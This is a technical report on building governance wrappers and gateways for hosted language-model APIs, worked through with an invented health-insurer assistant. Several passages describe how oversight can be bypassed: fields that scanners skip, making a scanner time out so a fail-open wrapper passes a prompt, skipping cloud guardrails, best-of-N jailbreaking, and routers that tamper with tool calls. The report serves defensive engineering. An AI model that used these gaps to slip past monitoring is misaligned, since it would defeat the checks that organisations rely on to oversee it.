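# Building a governance wrapper around language-model APIs: policy checks, audit logging and output scanning

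## What a governance wrapper is and what it can see

A governance wrapper is a layer of software that an organisation puts between its own applications and the language models it rents from providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Providers run the models on their own machines and sell access through a hosted API. A customer's program sends text to the API over the internet and receives an answer, but the customer never holds a copy of the model. The wrapper applies the organisation's rules to each outgoing request, records what happened, and scans the answer for faults such as invented claims or abusive language. Some wrappers are code libraries inside one application, and others are separate network services that many applications share. Providers filter traffic too, but they apply their own rules and don't know each customer's internal ones, such as an insurer's ban on its marketing team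 sending out claims data.

This report uses an invented example throughout, a US health insurer whose assistant answers members' questions about coverage from the insurer's plan documents. The assistant gives 100,000 answers a day, each with about 1,500 tokens of input and 300 of output, for a daily total of about 150 million tokens in and 30 million out. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, often a word or part of one. By OpenAI's rule of thumb, 100 tokens of English are about 75 words, so the assistant reads around 1,100 words for every 225-word answer.

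### One call, there and back

Suppose a member types, "Does my plan pay for a second MRI this year?" The application does not forward that sentence alone. It first searches the plan documents, picks the passages that look most relevant and copies them into the request. This step is retrieval, and engineers call the whole arrangement retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The answer can then rest on the plan's own wording and not on whatever the model absorbed about health insurance in training. The finished request has four parts (the token counts are as invented as the insurer):

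| Part of the request | Where it comes from | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt: standing instructions, such as "answer only from the plan text" | The insurer's developers | 300 |
| Tool definitions: a list of functions the model may call | The insurer's developers | 150 |
| Retrieved documents | The search step | 1,000 |
| User text | The member | 50 |

The member wrote about 3% of what the model receives. A wrapper that checks only the member's text leaves the other 97% unchecked, including any plan document that someone has tampered with.

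Each request normally stands alone, so the application resends the earlier turns of a conversation with each new one. OpenAI can also store the history on its own servers, in which case the application sends only the newest turn and an identifier for the earlier exchange. The model then uses the full conversation, but the request that passes through the wrapper may contain only one sentence. An organisation that wants to check the whole context has to keep its own copy of the earlier turns or forbid the feature.

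The API returns the answer text, a count of the tokens in and out, and a stop reason, a short code for why the model stopped writing. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven. The usual one, `end_turn`, means that the model finished by itself. Two others, `max_tokens` and `model_context_window_exceeded`, mean that the text was cut off by a length limit. For the insurer, a cut-off answer can be worse than none, because "Yes, your plan pays for a second scan" may be missing the clause that requires approval in advance. The code `refusal` means that the provider's side declined to answer. It arrives with HTTP status 200, the web's code for success, so a wrapper that checks only for error codes will count a refusal as an answer.

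The code `tool_use` means the exchange is not over. In a tool call, the model names a function and fills in its arguments, and another program has to run the function. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model itself runs nothing. Suppose the insurer's assistant has one tool, which looks up how much of the deductible a member still has to pay before the plan starts paying. The sequence runs as follows.

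1. The application sends the member's question, together with the tool definition.
2. The response contains no answer yet, just the function's name and a member number.
3. The application runs the lookup in the insurer's own database.
4. The application sends a second request with everything so far plus the result.
5. The second response contains the answer.

One question has produced two calls, and the wrapper has to link them so that the record makes sense later. Providers also run some tools themselves, such as web search. With these tools, the model may search, read and search again several times within a single call, up to a default limit that Anthropic sets at ten rounds. The response usually shows what ran and what came back, but the wrapper sees this only after the tools have run.

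### Where a wrapper can act

A wrapper can intervene before the call, while the answer is arriving, or after the answer is complete. The documentation for LiteLLM, a gateway (a wrapper that runs as a shared network service), describes how these options differ.

Before calling the model, the wrapper has the entire request, and nothing has left the organisation yet. It can block the request, let it through or rewrite it, for instance by masking a member number. According to LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail*, a check at this point can receive the texts, images, tool definitions, past tool calls, model name, full list of messages with their roles, and identity of the user and team behind the request. The check adds delay because the member has to wait for it to finish before the model starts.

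LiteLLM's `during_call` mode saves this wait by running the check alongside the model. LiteLLM's *Guardrails* explains that the mode checks the input, not the answer, and holds the response until the check finishes. It can stop the response to a bad input from reaching the user, but it can't reliably keep a member number from the provider, because the request may go out before the check finishes.

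Acting during the answer means dealing with streaming, the practice of sending an answer piece by piece while the model is still producing it. The pieces are small. In OpenAI's own example a joke arrives as "Why", then "don't", then "scientists". A scanner that has received "Your plan does" cannot tell whether "not" comes next, and OpenAI itself cautions that partial answers are harder to moderate. There are a few ways to cope:

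- Pass every piece on at once and scan the full text at the end. This is how LiteLLM treats an ordinary custom check on a streamed answer. The check can log a fault but cannot block it, since the user already has the text.
- Hold every piece until the full answer has passed. LiteLLM does this by default for some of its built-in checks. It works, and it gives up the speed that streaming was for.
- Hold back only the last few characters, so that a pattern never slips through split across two pieces. That suits a member number. It does little for a false statement, which may take a paragraph to reveal itself.

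The wrapper has the most information after the call, when it has the complete text of the answer, the stop reason, the token counts and the documents that went in. If the user has not yet received the answer, the wrapper can still block or replace it. It can also scan the answer only for the record, and LiteLLM has a background mode for this that adds no delay and changes nothing. LiteLLM lists more than fifty checks and filters that an organisation can attach at various points. They cover personal data, toxicity, whether the answer matches the source documents, and which tools a model may call.

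Text can pass through a wrapper without being scanned. LiteLLM's notes on its connector to Lakera, a commercial scanning service, describe a test in which flagged text reached the provider because it appeared only in a request's `instructions` field. When the connector checks unstreamed chat answers, it reads one response format and skips the native formats of OpenAI's Responses API and Anthropic's API. OpenAI's moderation service, which scores text for harmful content, covers the arguments and results of tool calls but not the tools' names, descriptions or schemas. A builder can find these gaps by putting a harmless marker phrase in each field in turn and noting which ones the scanner detects.

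### What stays out of view

No wrapper can observe a model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) or its internal activations (the values it computes while processing a text), because both stay on the provider's machines. Researchers who have direct access to a model can study both for signs of what it is doing, but a customer of a hosted API gets only text and a few counts.

Most of the model's reasoning is hidden too. Current models typically work through a problem in a long private text before they answer. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting returns this raw text. A customer can request a summary, which a different model writes, but the newer Claude models return no summary by default. The API also returns an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the wrapper can store but not read. OpenAI withholds its models' reasoning text as well, but it reports the number of reasoning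 tokens, which runs from a few hundred to tens of thousands, and bills them as output. A customer can therefore tell from the bill that the model did a lot of work on a two-line answer, but not what the work was. The insurer's 300 output tokens count only the visible answer, and any hidden reasoning would add to that number.

Hidden reasoning also limits what a wrapper can change. The application can send the encrypted copy of the reasoning back with the next turn, and must do so while a tool call is in progress. On its latest models, Anthropic then checks that the system prompt, the tools and the earlier messages are unchanged. If the wrapper has altered any of them, the request can fail with an error. A wrapper that masks member numbers therefore has to mask them the same way on every turn, starting with the first.

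A wrapper also cannot see calls that bypass it. Calling Anthropic or OpenAI directly takes only a valid key and a few lines at a command prompt. If a developer at the insurer uses a personal key, or an old one that nobody cancelled, the wrapper's records will omit those calls but still look complete. InfoQ's *Governing AI in the Cloud*, a guide for software architects, makes finding such "shadow AI" its first step, before any enforcement. That order seems right, because the wrapper can't enforce rules on calls that bypass it.

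The wrapper also cannot see what a tool does once it has been called. It can record that the model requested a deductible lookup for a certain member and what figure came back, but not whether the database held the right figure or whether the lookup also wrote to some other system. This is tolerable for a read-only tool, but if a tool sends letters or changes a member's address, the organisation needs controls and logs in the tool itself.

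### Scores, flags and how to count mistakes

Many of the scanners that a wrapper relies on are classifiers, programs that sort items into categories and attach a score to each verdict. OpenAI's moderation service gives each category of harm a score from 0 to 1. A higher score means that the classifier is more confident the category applies, not that the content is worse. Without testing, a score of 0.8 cannot be assumed to mean that the category applies eight times in ten. The organisation picks a threshold above which content is flagged, and decides separately what to do about flagged content. OpenAI notes that thresholds may need resetting as it upgrades the underlying model. A polite refusal to help with something dangerous can also be flagged, because it mentions the danger.

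Four numbers describe how well a scanner does. Imagine a test on 1,000 answers that people have already labelled by hand:

| | Scanner flags it | Scanner passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly bad | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Acceptable | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all answers that are bad (100 of 1,000, or 10%). Recall is the share of bad answers that the scanner flags (80 of 100, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of acceptable answers that it flags (90 of 900, or 10%). Precision is the share of flagged answers that are bad (80 of 170, or about 47%). People often confuse precision with the false positive rate. This scanner flags only one acceptable answer in ten, yet more than half of its flags are wrong, because acceptable answers outnumber bad ones nine to one. If bad answers became rarer while recall and the false positive rate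 stayed the same, precision would fall further.

If 2% of the insurer's answers contain an unsupported claim (a statement that the retrieved plan documents do not bear out) and 0.01% contain toxic text (hateful, harassing, threatening, sexual or self-harm-promoting content), then each day 2,000 answers have an unsupported claim and 10 have toxic text. Both rates are invented, and a real insurer would have to estimate its own by having people read a random sample of answers. The sample would need to be large for toxic text, because at a rate of one in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 answers would contain none about nine times in ten. Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is close to useless as a selling point when rates are this low, because a scanner that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate on unsupported claims and 99.99% accurate on toxic text.

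## Choosing where the wrapper runs and what happens when it fails

Where a wrapper runs matters as much as its rules, because its location determines which calls it can intercept. An organisation can put it in one of four places: a library inside each application, a shared gateway, a cloud platform's built-in guardrails, or an egress proxy, the server that handles a company's outbound internet traffic.

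| Placement | What it can enforce | How calls bypass it by accident | Who maintains it | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | Any rule, with full knowledge of the user and the task | A team forgets to include it or stays on an old version | Every application team | The checks only |
| Gateway | Any rule on requests and answers, plus access and budgets across teams | An application still has its own provider key | One platform team | One network hop, plus the checks |
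| Cloud guardrails | The filters that the cloud company offers | A permission doesn't require them, or the application calls a model elsewhere | The cloud company runs the filters, and the customer sets the permissions | The filters' running time |
| Egress proxy | Which outside addresses programs may reach, and content if it decrypts traffic | A laptop is off the company network, or a cloud server has its own route out | The network security team | One hop, plus any decryption |

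A library has the most context because it runs inside the application. In the insurer's assistant, it can distinguish text from the plan documents from text the member wrote. A gateway can do this only if the application labels the parts. But updating a library across a company is slow. If the insurer had twelve applications and wanted to ban a model by Monday, twelve teams would have to release new versions. Even then, each application would still hold an API key that works without the library.

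The risk with cloud guardrails is that callers leave them out. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers guardrails in Bedrock, its service for renting models from several companies. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025) introduced a condition that administrators can add to access permissions so that Bedrock rejects any call without the required guardrail. Without the condition, callers can skip the filters, and the monitoring company Datadog has an automated check for permissions that lack it. The Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod reported that the condition did not work for calls in which Bedrock runs the model on the user's behalf, including its built-in document retrieval, and that those calls could fail with an access error. It also reported that a caller might avoid the filters by using input tags, which mark the parts of a prompt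 to check.

AWS can also check text from models that run elsewhere, through a separate function called ApplyGuardrail. The insurer could use it on answers from OpenAI, but its own code would have to make the extra call each time, and a developer can forget to add that call as easily as they can forget to use a library.

An egress proxy is a poor place for content rules. Calls to providers are encrypted, so the proxy can read them only if the company installs its own certificate on every machine, and it then has to parse each provider's format. The proxy is much better at blocking addresses. If the insurer lets only its gateway connect to OpenAI and Anthropic, a developer who calls either one directly from the office gets a failed connection. The rule won't catch purchased software that calls a model from the vendor's servers.

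These placements work well together. For the insurer, a sensible arrangement is a gateway that applies the rules, a few lines of library code that label the parts of each request, and an egress rule that catches requests bypassing the gateway.

### How PayPal built its gateway

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes PayPal's Cosmos LLM Gateway. More than 12,000 developers and hundreds of business uses depend on it to reach over 100 models. The gateway handles roughly 200 billion tokens a day, about 1,100 times the insurer's traffic.

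PayPal built the gateway on Envoy, an open-source proxy that forwards network traffic and accepts add-ons. The engineers divided the work according to what makes each job slow. Deciding whether a call may go out means looking things up, such as who the caller is and how much of a budget remains. A separate program, the control service, does this. Handling the answer needs no lookups, but a streamed answer can arrive in thousands of chunks, and a trip to another program for each chunk would add up. A small filter inside Envoy handles the chunks instead. One request goes through these steps:

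1. Envoy holds the request until the whole body has arrived, because the model's name is in the body.
2. The control service authenticates the caller, checks that the caller may use this model, obtains a credential for the provider, and applies rate and spending limits.
3. The filter rewrites the request in the provider's format, and Envoy sends it.
4. As the answer streams back, the filter translates each chunk and counts the tokens.
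5. When the answer ends, the control service takes the token counts, prices the call and records the spending.

A third program gathers metrics from a copy of the traffic, so it can't hold anything up.

By default, then, nothing outside Envoy delays a streamed answer. A wrapper that scans answers before users see them has to delay them. PayPal makes an exception to its default for applications whose data-protection rules require changes to the answer. The insurer's assistant would need the same exception for every answer if it checked claims against the plan documents.

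PayPal's applications hold no provider keys on this path, an arrangement called credential brokering. Developers authenticate to the gateway with a personal token tied to their company identity, and applications use a credential tied to their registration. The gateway then obtains the provider's credential itself and never passes it back. Where a provider supports it, the gateway uses its own cloud identity or a short-lived credential instead of a permanent key. A leaked application configuration file therefore contains nothing that OpenAI or Anthropic would accept.

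Brokering also prevents a common accidental bypass, because an application without a key can't call the provider directly. It doesn't stop a developer from using a personal key, which is one reason to keep the egress rule.

PayPal's gateway took about 45,000 lines of Go code and 7,000 of Rust, plus 35,000 lines of Go tests. PayPal had first tried an existing proxy, which handled basic routing but at the time lacked support for live voice traffic, access rules based on identity, enforceable budgets and the kind of cloud credentials PayPal wanted. An insurer with one text assistant needs much less of this and should probably start from an existing product.

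### What the latency figures cover

PayPal measured the delay the gateway adds by sending requests to a mock provider that always took 110 milliseconds to reply, then subtracting that time from the total. On two small servers handling 2,257 requests a second, the gateway added a median of 4 ms, and no more than 11 ms for 99% of requests. Halving the load changed neither figure, four servers did about as well as two, and no request failed.

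Sasidharan and colleagues acknowledge that the test was narrow. It covered the core request path: authentication, finding the model, obtaining the credential and rewriting the request. It left out all processing of the response body, including translating streamed chunks. Every simulated user shared one credential, so the control service could authenticate them from memory without a fresh lookup. The load generator ran in the same cluster as the gateway, and the test did not include higher loads. Production delay also depends on which policies and features an application turns on.

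So the 4 ms covers only the extra hop and some bookkeeping, not governance as a whole. The insurer's hundred thousand answers a day average a little over one a second, and a peak of twenty times that would be about 1% of the load PayPal tested. Members won't notice the hop, but they may well notice the delay from the scanners, which have to read the text and often run models of their own.

### What to do when a part breaks

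*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), a paper about gateways for AI tools, warns that a gateway can become a single point of failure. It recommends spare copies, health checks and a clear choice between failing closed (stopping the request when a check breaks) and failing open (letting it through). PayPal's engineers made that choice separately for each component:

| What breaks | What PayPal's gateway does |
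|---|---|
| The control service is down | Rejects the request |
| An access rule produces an error | Denies access |
| A spending rule produces an error | Denies the request if the rule is in force; only logs the error in shadow mode |
| A data-protection check can't finish | Does not send the request |
| The model list or rules are invalid at startup | Refuses to start |
| An update to the rules fails to load | Keeps the last good version |
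| The metrics service is down | Carries on as normal |
| The user disconnects partway through an answer | Still writes the usage record |

Shadow mode means running a rule on live traffic and recording what it would have done, without enforcing it. PayPal starts new budgets this way so that a mistake in one can't cut off the whole company.

Access control and data protection fail closed, while monitoring fails open. This makes sense because a privacy rule has to keep working during an outage to protect anyone, but a broken dashboard is no reason to turn away users. The insurer can copy most of the table, though it might let the budget check fail open. An hour without that check would probably just use some extra tokens, and refusing members' questions seems worse.

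The table has no row for scanners that check answers for unsupported claims or toxic text, and those are the hard cases for the insurer. The assistant gives about 4,170 answers in an average hour, and at the hypothetical rate of 2%, about 83 contain an unsupported claim. A scanner with 80% recall would flag about 67 of them. If that scanner goes down for an hour and the wrapper fails open, those 67 answers reach members, some of whom may book a medical scan that their plan won't pay for. If the wrapper fails closed, more than 4,000 members whose answers were good get no answer.

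A better option than either is to show members the relevant plan passages, which the application has already found, along with a phone number, and leave out the model's answer during the outage. Members get less help, but they won't see coverage the model made up. Questions about office hours or how to reset a password could still go through.

Toxic text is much rarer. If one answer in 10,000 is toxic, an hour's outage would let through an average of less than 0.5 toxic answers. The insurer could reasonably fail open, store the unscanned answers and scan them once the service recovers. A service for children might fail closed instead.

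Operators also need to plan for the audit log failing. While the main store is down, the wrapper can write records to a local disk, which keeps the assistant running without losing them. If the outage lasts long enough, the disk will fill, and operators have to decide beforehand whether the assistant then stops. For a health insurer, stopping is the safer default, since the insurer may later have to explain what the assistant told a member.

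Failing open can also let an attacker bypass a scanner by making it fail. For example, a very long or malformed prompt might make the scanner time out, and a wrapper that treats a timeout as a pass would let the prompt through. The wrapper should therefore distinguish a general outage from a failure on one item. If the scanner is handling other text normally but fails on a single prompt, the wrapper should treat that prompt as flagged.

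Each component that fails closed also makes the assistant less available. If five such components are each up 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all five are up at once only about 99.5% of the time, and the insurer turns away about 500 questions a day on average. PayPal reports 99.999% availability for its gateway, which at the insurer's volume would mean losing about one question a day. Much of that availability comes from spare copies, along with careful restarts. PayPal starts new copies before it removes old ones and lets the old ones finish their current work. It has deployed new versions more than ten times during live voice traffic without dropping a call.

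During an outage, engineers will want an emergency route straight to the provider. Using one means failing open on every check at once. It also requires each application to keep a provider key, which defeats the purpose of having the gateway hold the keys. A second gateway in another region costs more, but it keeps enforcing the rules.

### The risk of putting every key in one place

A gateway handles every prompt and holds, or can obtain, the credentials for every provider, so anyone who breaks into it may get both. Sasidharan and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that the gateway must meet the security standard of the most sensitive application it serves. The 2026 record of the open-source gateway LiteLLM suggests that this standard is hard to meet.

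On March 24, attackers uploaded two poisoned versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The malicious code collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets. In its *Security Update* (2026), LiteLLM says it believes the attack originated from Trivy, a security scanner used in its build process. LiteLLM says the versions were live for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the exposure at 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures deserve more weight because it runs the index.

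The number of victims is less certain. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, had confirmed a breach linked to the attack. Later estimates put the number of exposed organisations at about 2,500, but the security company Corgea (2026) cautioned that those totals don't prove LiteLLM alone was responsible.

It happened again on October 21, by a different route. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) describes how someone at LiteLLM published a file in May containing the master key to an internal tool. The team noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key. On October 10 an attacker used the key to enter the tool and take an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account on GitHub, where the project keeps its code. The attacker then used that token to steal two engineers' tokens.

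Releases normally needed approval from an account locked to a physical device in the office. LiteLLM had relaxed that rule the same week so that any two engineers could approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Wang notes that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway.

The official Docker image, a ready-to-run package of the gateway, had been safe in March but was compromised in October. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that four Docker labels, including `latest` and `main-stable`, pointed to poisoned images, and that the malware took provider keys from the gateway's own database. LiteLLM's official release system had built and signed the bad version, so a valid signature gave no protection. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*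 (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, and that the attacker was trying out stolen cloud credentials within hours. As of October 26, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

Attackers have also targeted running gateways. *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, an entry in NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, describes a fault in the code that LiteLLM used to check callers' keys. An attacker without a valid key could exploit it to read the gateway's database, including the credentials it managed. The Hacker News (2026) reported attacks within 36 hours of the flaw becoming public. Other gateways are left open through carelessness. Shriki (2026), of Wiz, found in *Off Guard* that nearly one in ten of about 3,000 internet-facing LiteLLM gateways accepted a default master key or required no login. Wiz also found that a logged-in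 user could take full control of the server through the feature for writing custom guardrails.

Running the wrapper as a library isn't safe either. LiteLLM is also available as a library, and the October malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even for programs that never used LiteLLM. Without a gateway, an organisation also has provider keys scattered across many applications, where they are hard to find or cancel. A break-in does more damage with a gateway, but there are fewer places to defend. For an organisation with several applications, a gateway seems the better choice, provided it is looked after as carefully as a payment system.

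Some precautions follow directly from these cases:

- Install exact versions. PyPI recommends a lock file, which lists each package with a checksum of its contents. It estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations in March simply took the newest version. With Docker, the equivalent is to name an image by its checksum, because a label such as `latest` can change overnight.
- Wait before upgrading. PyPI suggests a "cooldown" of, for example, three days, and both poisoned releases were gone within three hours.
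- Keep the gateway off the public internet, replace any default keys, and let it connect only to the addresses it needs. In both attacks the malware sent stolen secrets to domains that imitated LiteLLM's name, and a strict egress rule would have blocked those uploads.
- Revoke an exposed key at once. Deleting the file that contained it is not enough.

A cooldown conflicts with the need to patch quickly. Attackers exploited the key-check flaw within 36 hours, half the length of a three-day cooldown. PyPI therefore advises pairing the cooldown with a tool that watches for known flaws and lets security fixes through early. Someone still has to judge whether an urgent release is a genuine fix.

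### When the wrapper sends text to outsiders

Renting a gateway from another company removes the maintenance work but adds a party that can read and alter every call. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) cites a study of 428 commodity routers, which are services that forward calls to models. The study found that some routers inserted malicious code into the tool calls they returned, some accessed decoy credentials, and one moved money out of a wallet the researchers had set up. An established vendor with a contract is a different matter from an anonymous reseller, but both have the access needed to do these things.

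A scanning service receives the user's text even if it doesn't run the model that answers the question. The software company WSO2 documents a gateway feature that masks personal data by calling AWS's guardrails. The model provider then doesn't receive a member's number, but AWS does, because it has to read the text to find the number. US health-privacy law generally requires an insurer to sign a contract with any vendor that handles members' health information on its behalf, including a scanning service that reads their questions.

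The insurer can limit the disclosure by finding and masking member numbers on its own machines, as PayPal does with a detection model inside its network, before sending the text to an outside scanner. Masking won't remove everything. The question "Does my plan pay for a second MRI this year?" contains no name or number, but the scanning company can still infer that one of the insurer's members has probably had a first.

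## What the model provider already filters, refuses and keeps

The provider runs its own checks on any request that passes the insurer's. Anthropic and OpenAI both run automatic filters, decline some requests and may keep copies of the text for weeks. The wrapper has to recognise refusals, and its rules have to account for which models and features may store what a member typed.

### How a refusal arrives

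Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes three kinds of refusal, which look quite different to a customer's software:

| What happened | What the wrapper receives | Does a count of failed calls show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifier stopped the answer | HTTP 200, the stop reason `refusal` and a policy category such as `cyber` | No |
| The request failed an input or copyright check | A 400 error | Yes |
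| The model itself declined | Ordinary text that happens to be a refusal | No |

If the classifier stopped 0.1% of the insurer's answers (a hypothetical rate), a hundred members a day would get no answer or only part of one, since the classifier can stop an answer after it has started. The wrapper would miss these cases unless it counted refusals separately.

The same problem affects batch jobs, in which a customer submits many requests at once and collects the results later. Anthropic marks a refused item as `succeeded`. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running longer tasks, a refused turn can have the normal stop reason `end_turn`, so the wrapper also has to check the `stop_details` field.

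A refusal can also affect later questions, because the application resends the conversation history each time, including the text that triggered the classifier. Anthropic warns that the refusals will continue until the application removes or rewords that turn, or clears the history. A member who triggered the classifier by asking about cover for an anthrax vaccine might then get no answer about a clinic's opening hours. Removing the one turn is usually better than clearing the history, because a follow-up such as "Does that include the second scan?" makes no sense without the earlier turns.

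Refusals that the model writes are harder to count because they have no code. The wrapper has to detect them by their wording, with a list of phrases or a small classifier. The insurer's system prompt restricts the assistant to the plan text, so "I can't find that in your plan documents" may be the answer the insurer wants, and the wrapper should count it separately from "I can't help with that."

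OpenAI's Chat Completions format puts the model's own refusals in a `refusal` field and uses the finish reason `content_filter` when a filter has left out text. A wrapper that serves both providers should translate all their signals into one internal label, or its refusal counts will cover only one provider.

### When a different model answers

Sending a refused request to the same model again usually produces another refusal, so Anthropic recommends trying a different Claude model. Either Anthropic's servers or the customer's software can make the switch, though Claude Haiku 5.5 has no server-side option. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* describes how this worked at the June 2026 launch of Claude Fable 5, when blocked questions about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry could go to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this happened in under 5% of sessions.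 The insurer's share would probably be far smaller, since few members ask about malware.

Fallback means the member still gets an answer, but it comes from a model the insurer may never have tested. If the insurer measured a 2% rate of unsupported claims on one model, it can't assume the same rate for the substitute.

The substitute model may also have different storage rules. AWS's *Data retention* explains that when Fable 5 declines a request on Bedrock and Opus 4.8 answers it, the call to Opus follows the rules for Opus. Copies of one question can therefore be stored under two policies. The wrapper should record the model it requested and the model that answered, and it should allow fallback only to models that the insurer has approved for health data.

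### Identifying the user to the provider

When a gateway holds the provider's credentials, every member's question reaches OpenAI from the same account. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* describes the `safety_identifier` field, in which the customer sends a string for each end user so that OpenAI can tell an abusive user's requests from everyone else's.

The string should not be a member number. Hashing the number (scrambling it with a fixed formula) doesn't hide it well. If member numbers have nine digits, anyone who knows the formula can hash all one billion of them and look for a match. A random code is safer, provided the insurer keeps the table that links codes to members.

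Anthropic offers user profiles, which hold information about a customer's own users. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, a health organisation may use these profiles but must not put health information in them, and Anthropic keeps each profile until the customer deletes it. The random code would also work in these profiles.

### What OpenAI stores

OpenAI does not train on API data unless a customer opts in, but it stores API data to monitor abuse and to run certain features. Its abuse-monitoring logs can contain prompts, answers and classifier results. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm. It also stores "application state", which is the data a feature needs to work, such as an uploaded file or a saved conversation.

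Customers can apply for one of two controls. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps their content out of the abuse logs. Zero data retention (ZDR) does that and also forces the `store` setting to false, so that OpenAI doesn't save responses. The Responses API saves each response for at least 30 days by default. Under Modified Abuse Monitoring, if a developer at the insurer forgot to set `store` to false, OpenAI would still keep members' questions.

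ZDR also depends on the endpoint, the address at which an API offers a particular function:

| OpenAI endpoint | Abuse log without special controls | Stored by the feature itself | Eligible for ZDR? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 30 days | At least 30 days, unless `store` is false | Yes |
| Chat Completions | 30 days | Nothing, with a few exceptions | Yes |
| Embeddings (used in document search) | 30 days | Nothing | Yes |
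| Moderations | Nothing | Nothing | Yes |
| Conversations | Until deleted | Until deleted | No |
| Files, vector stores, batches | 30 days | Until deleted | No |

Turning on ZDR does not stop ineligible endpoints from storing data, so the wrapper has to block those endpoints itself. The embeddings row is easy to overlook, but if the insurer's search step sends a member's question to OpenAI to find matching plan passages, that call contains health information just as the main call does.

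Eligible endpoints have exceptions as well. Background mode, for long-running requests, stores the response on disk for about ten minutes. Prompt caching, which saves work on repeated text, can leave encrypted data on the processing machines for up to 24 hours. If OpenAI's classifier flags an image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps it for manual review. This last exception could affect an assistant that accepts photographs, but not a text-only one.

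OpenAI may withdraw zero data retention (ZDR) approval for particular models and customers after written notice. Under Private Retention, it then stores the content in encrypted form and doesn't let its staff read it unless the law requires a review. Under Safety Retention, which OpenAI reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, it may keep flagged content and have people read it. Someone at the insurer has to be responsible for acting on such a notice, since the wrapper will not detect the change.

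### What Anthropic stores

Under its version of ZDR, Anthropic doesn't store prompts or answers once it has returned the answer. As with OpenAI, customers can still use API features that the arrangement doesn't cover, including batches, file storage and code execution. If Anthropic's safety systems flag a conversation, the company may keep it for up to two years despite the agreement.

Anthropic offers health organisations a separate arrangement called HIPAA readiness, after the US health-privacy law. It requires a business associate agreement (BAA), the vendor contract required under that law. HIPAA readiness allows Anthropic to store data with safeguards such as encryption and access controls, and Anthropic tells customers who have it that they don't also need zero data retention (ZDR). So the insurer doesn't have to choose a model based on whether the provider keeps a copy of its data,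 though the insurer's contracts with employers might still forbid this.

HIPAA readiness is also easier to enforce, because the API rejects most ineligible features with a 400 error, whereas ZDR would let them through. The remedy is to remove the feature from the request, but the wording of the error message (unavailable "without Zero Data Retention") could lead an engineer to buy ZDR instead. The API can't protect health details in a JSON schema, the template that tells the model which fields to return, because Anthropic caches schemas separately with weaker protection. A developer who listed a member's diagnoses as the permitted values of a field would put them in that cache.

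The strictest storage rule applies to Anthropic's most capable models. *Covered Models* lists Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and the corresponding Mythos models. Anthropic keeps prompts to these models and their answers for at least 30 days by default, and an organisation with zero data retention (ZDR) can get a 400 error when it calls one. The organisation can turn on retention for a single workspace, a subdivision of its account, and keep ZDR in the others. Claude Opus 5.5 is not on the list.

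### The dispute over keeping prompts

The 30-day rule took effect on June 9, 2026, and overrode existing zero-retention agreements for those models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks can't be detected from any single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the filters. Each version may look like just an odd question until it is compared with the others.

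OpenAI agrees about the problem. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. The companies disagree about who should hold the evidence. Anthropic predicted in a risk report that its rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, but called the rule essential. OpenAI argued in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that such rules conflict with many organisations' security duties and their promises to the people they serve.

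Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many regulated businesses told the company its rule was hard to accept. Having another company hold their data meant notifying their own customers and changing contracts. Some also work under rules about who may read certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and those rules would exclude a reviewer at Anthropic.

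There is a strong case for looking across requests, because no system can find a pattern over time without keeping some record of earlier requests. There is less reason for the provider to hold the text, and both companies have since built systems that let the customer hold it.

OpenAI's system is Private Safety Processing. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's summary of OpenAI's technical guide, dates the start of the rollout to September 22 and describes these steps:

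1. A classifier flags an exchange, or the system picks it as part of a sample.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage, where they expire after 30 days. The customer must not delete them sooner.
3. Automated checks look for patterns across related exchanges.
4. If they find one, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the alert but doesn't see the text. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share the content, for instance to appeal.

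Anthropic's equivalent, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), also keeps the text in storage that the customer controls. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that EFS entered public beta in November. Automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials. When they find something, EFS creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team, which includes no prompts or answers. Customer-owned storage, customer-held encryption keys and fully automated review are separate options, so the insurer would have to check that it had turned on all three.

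Anthropic has also offered some customers ZDR on the Fable models until they can move to EFS. The offer covers "their own internal business applications", which may well exclude an assistant that talks to members.

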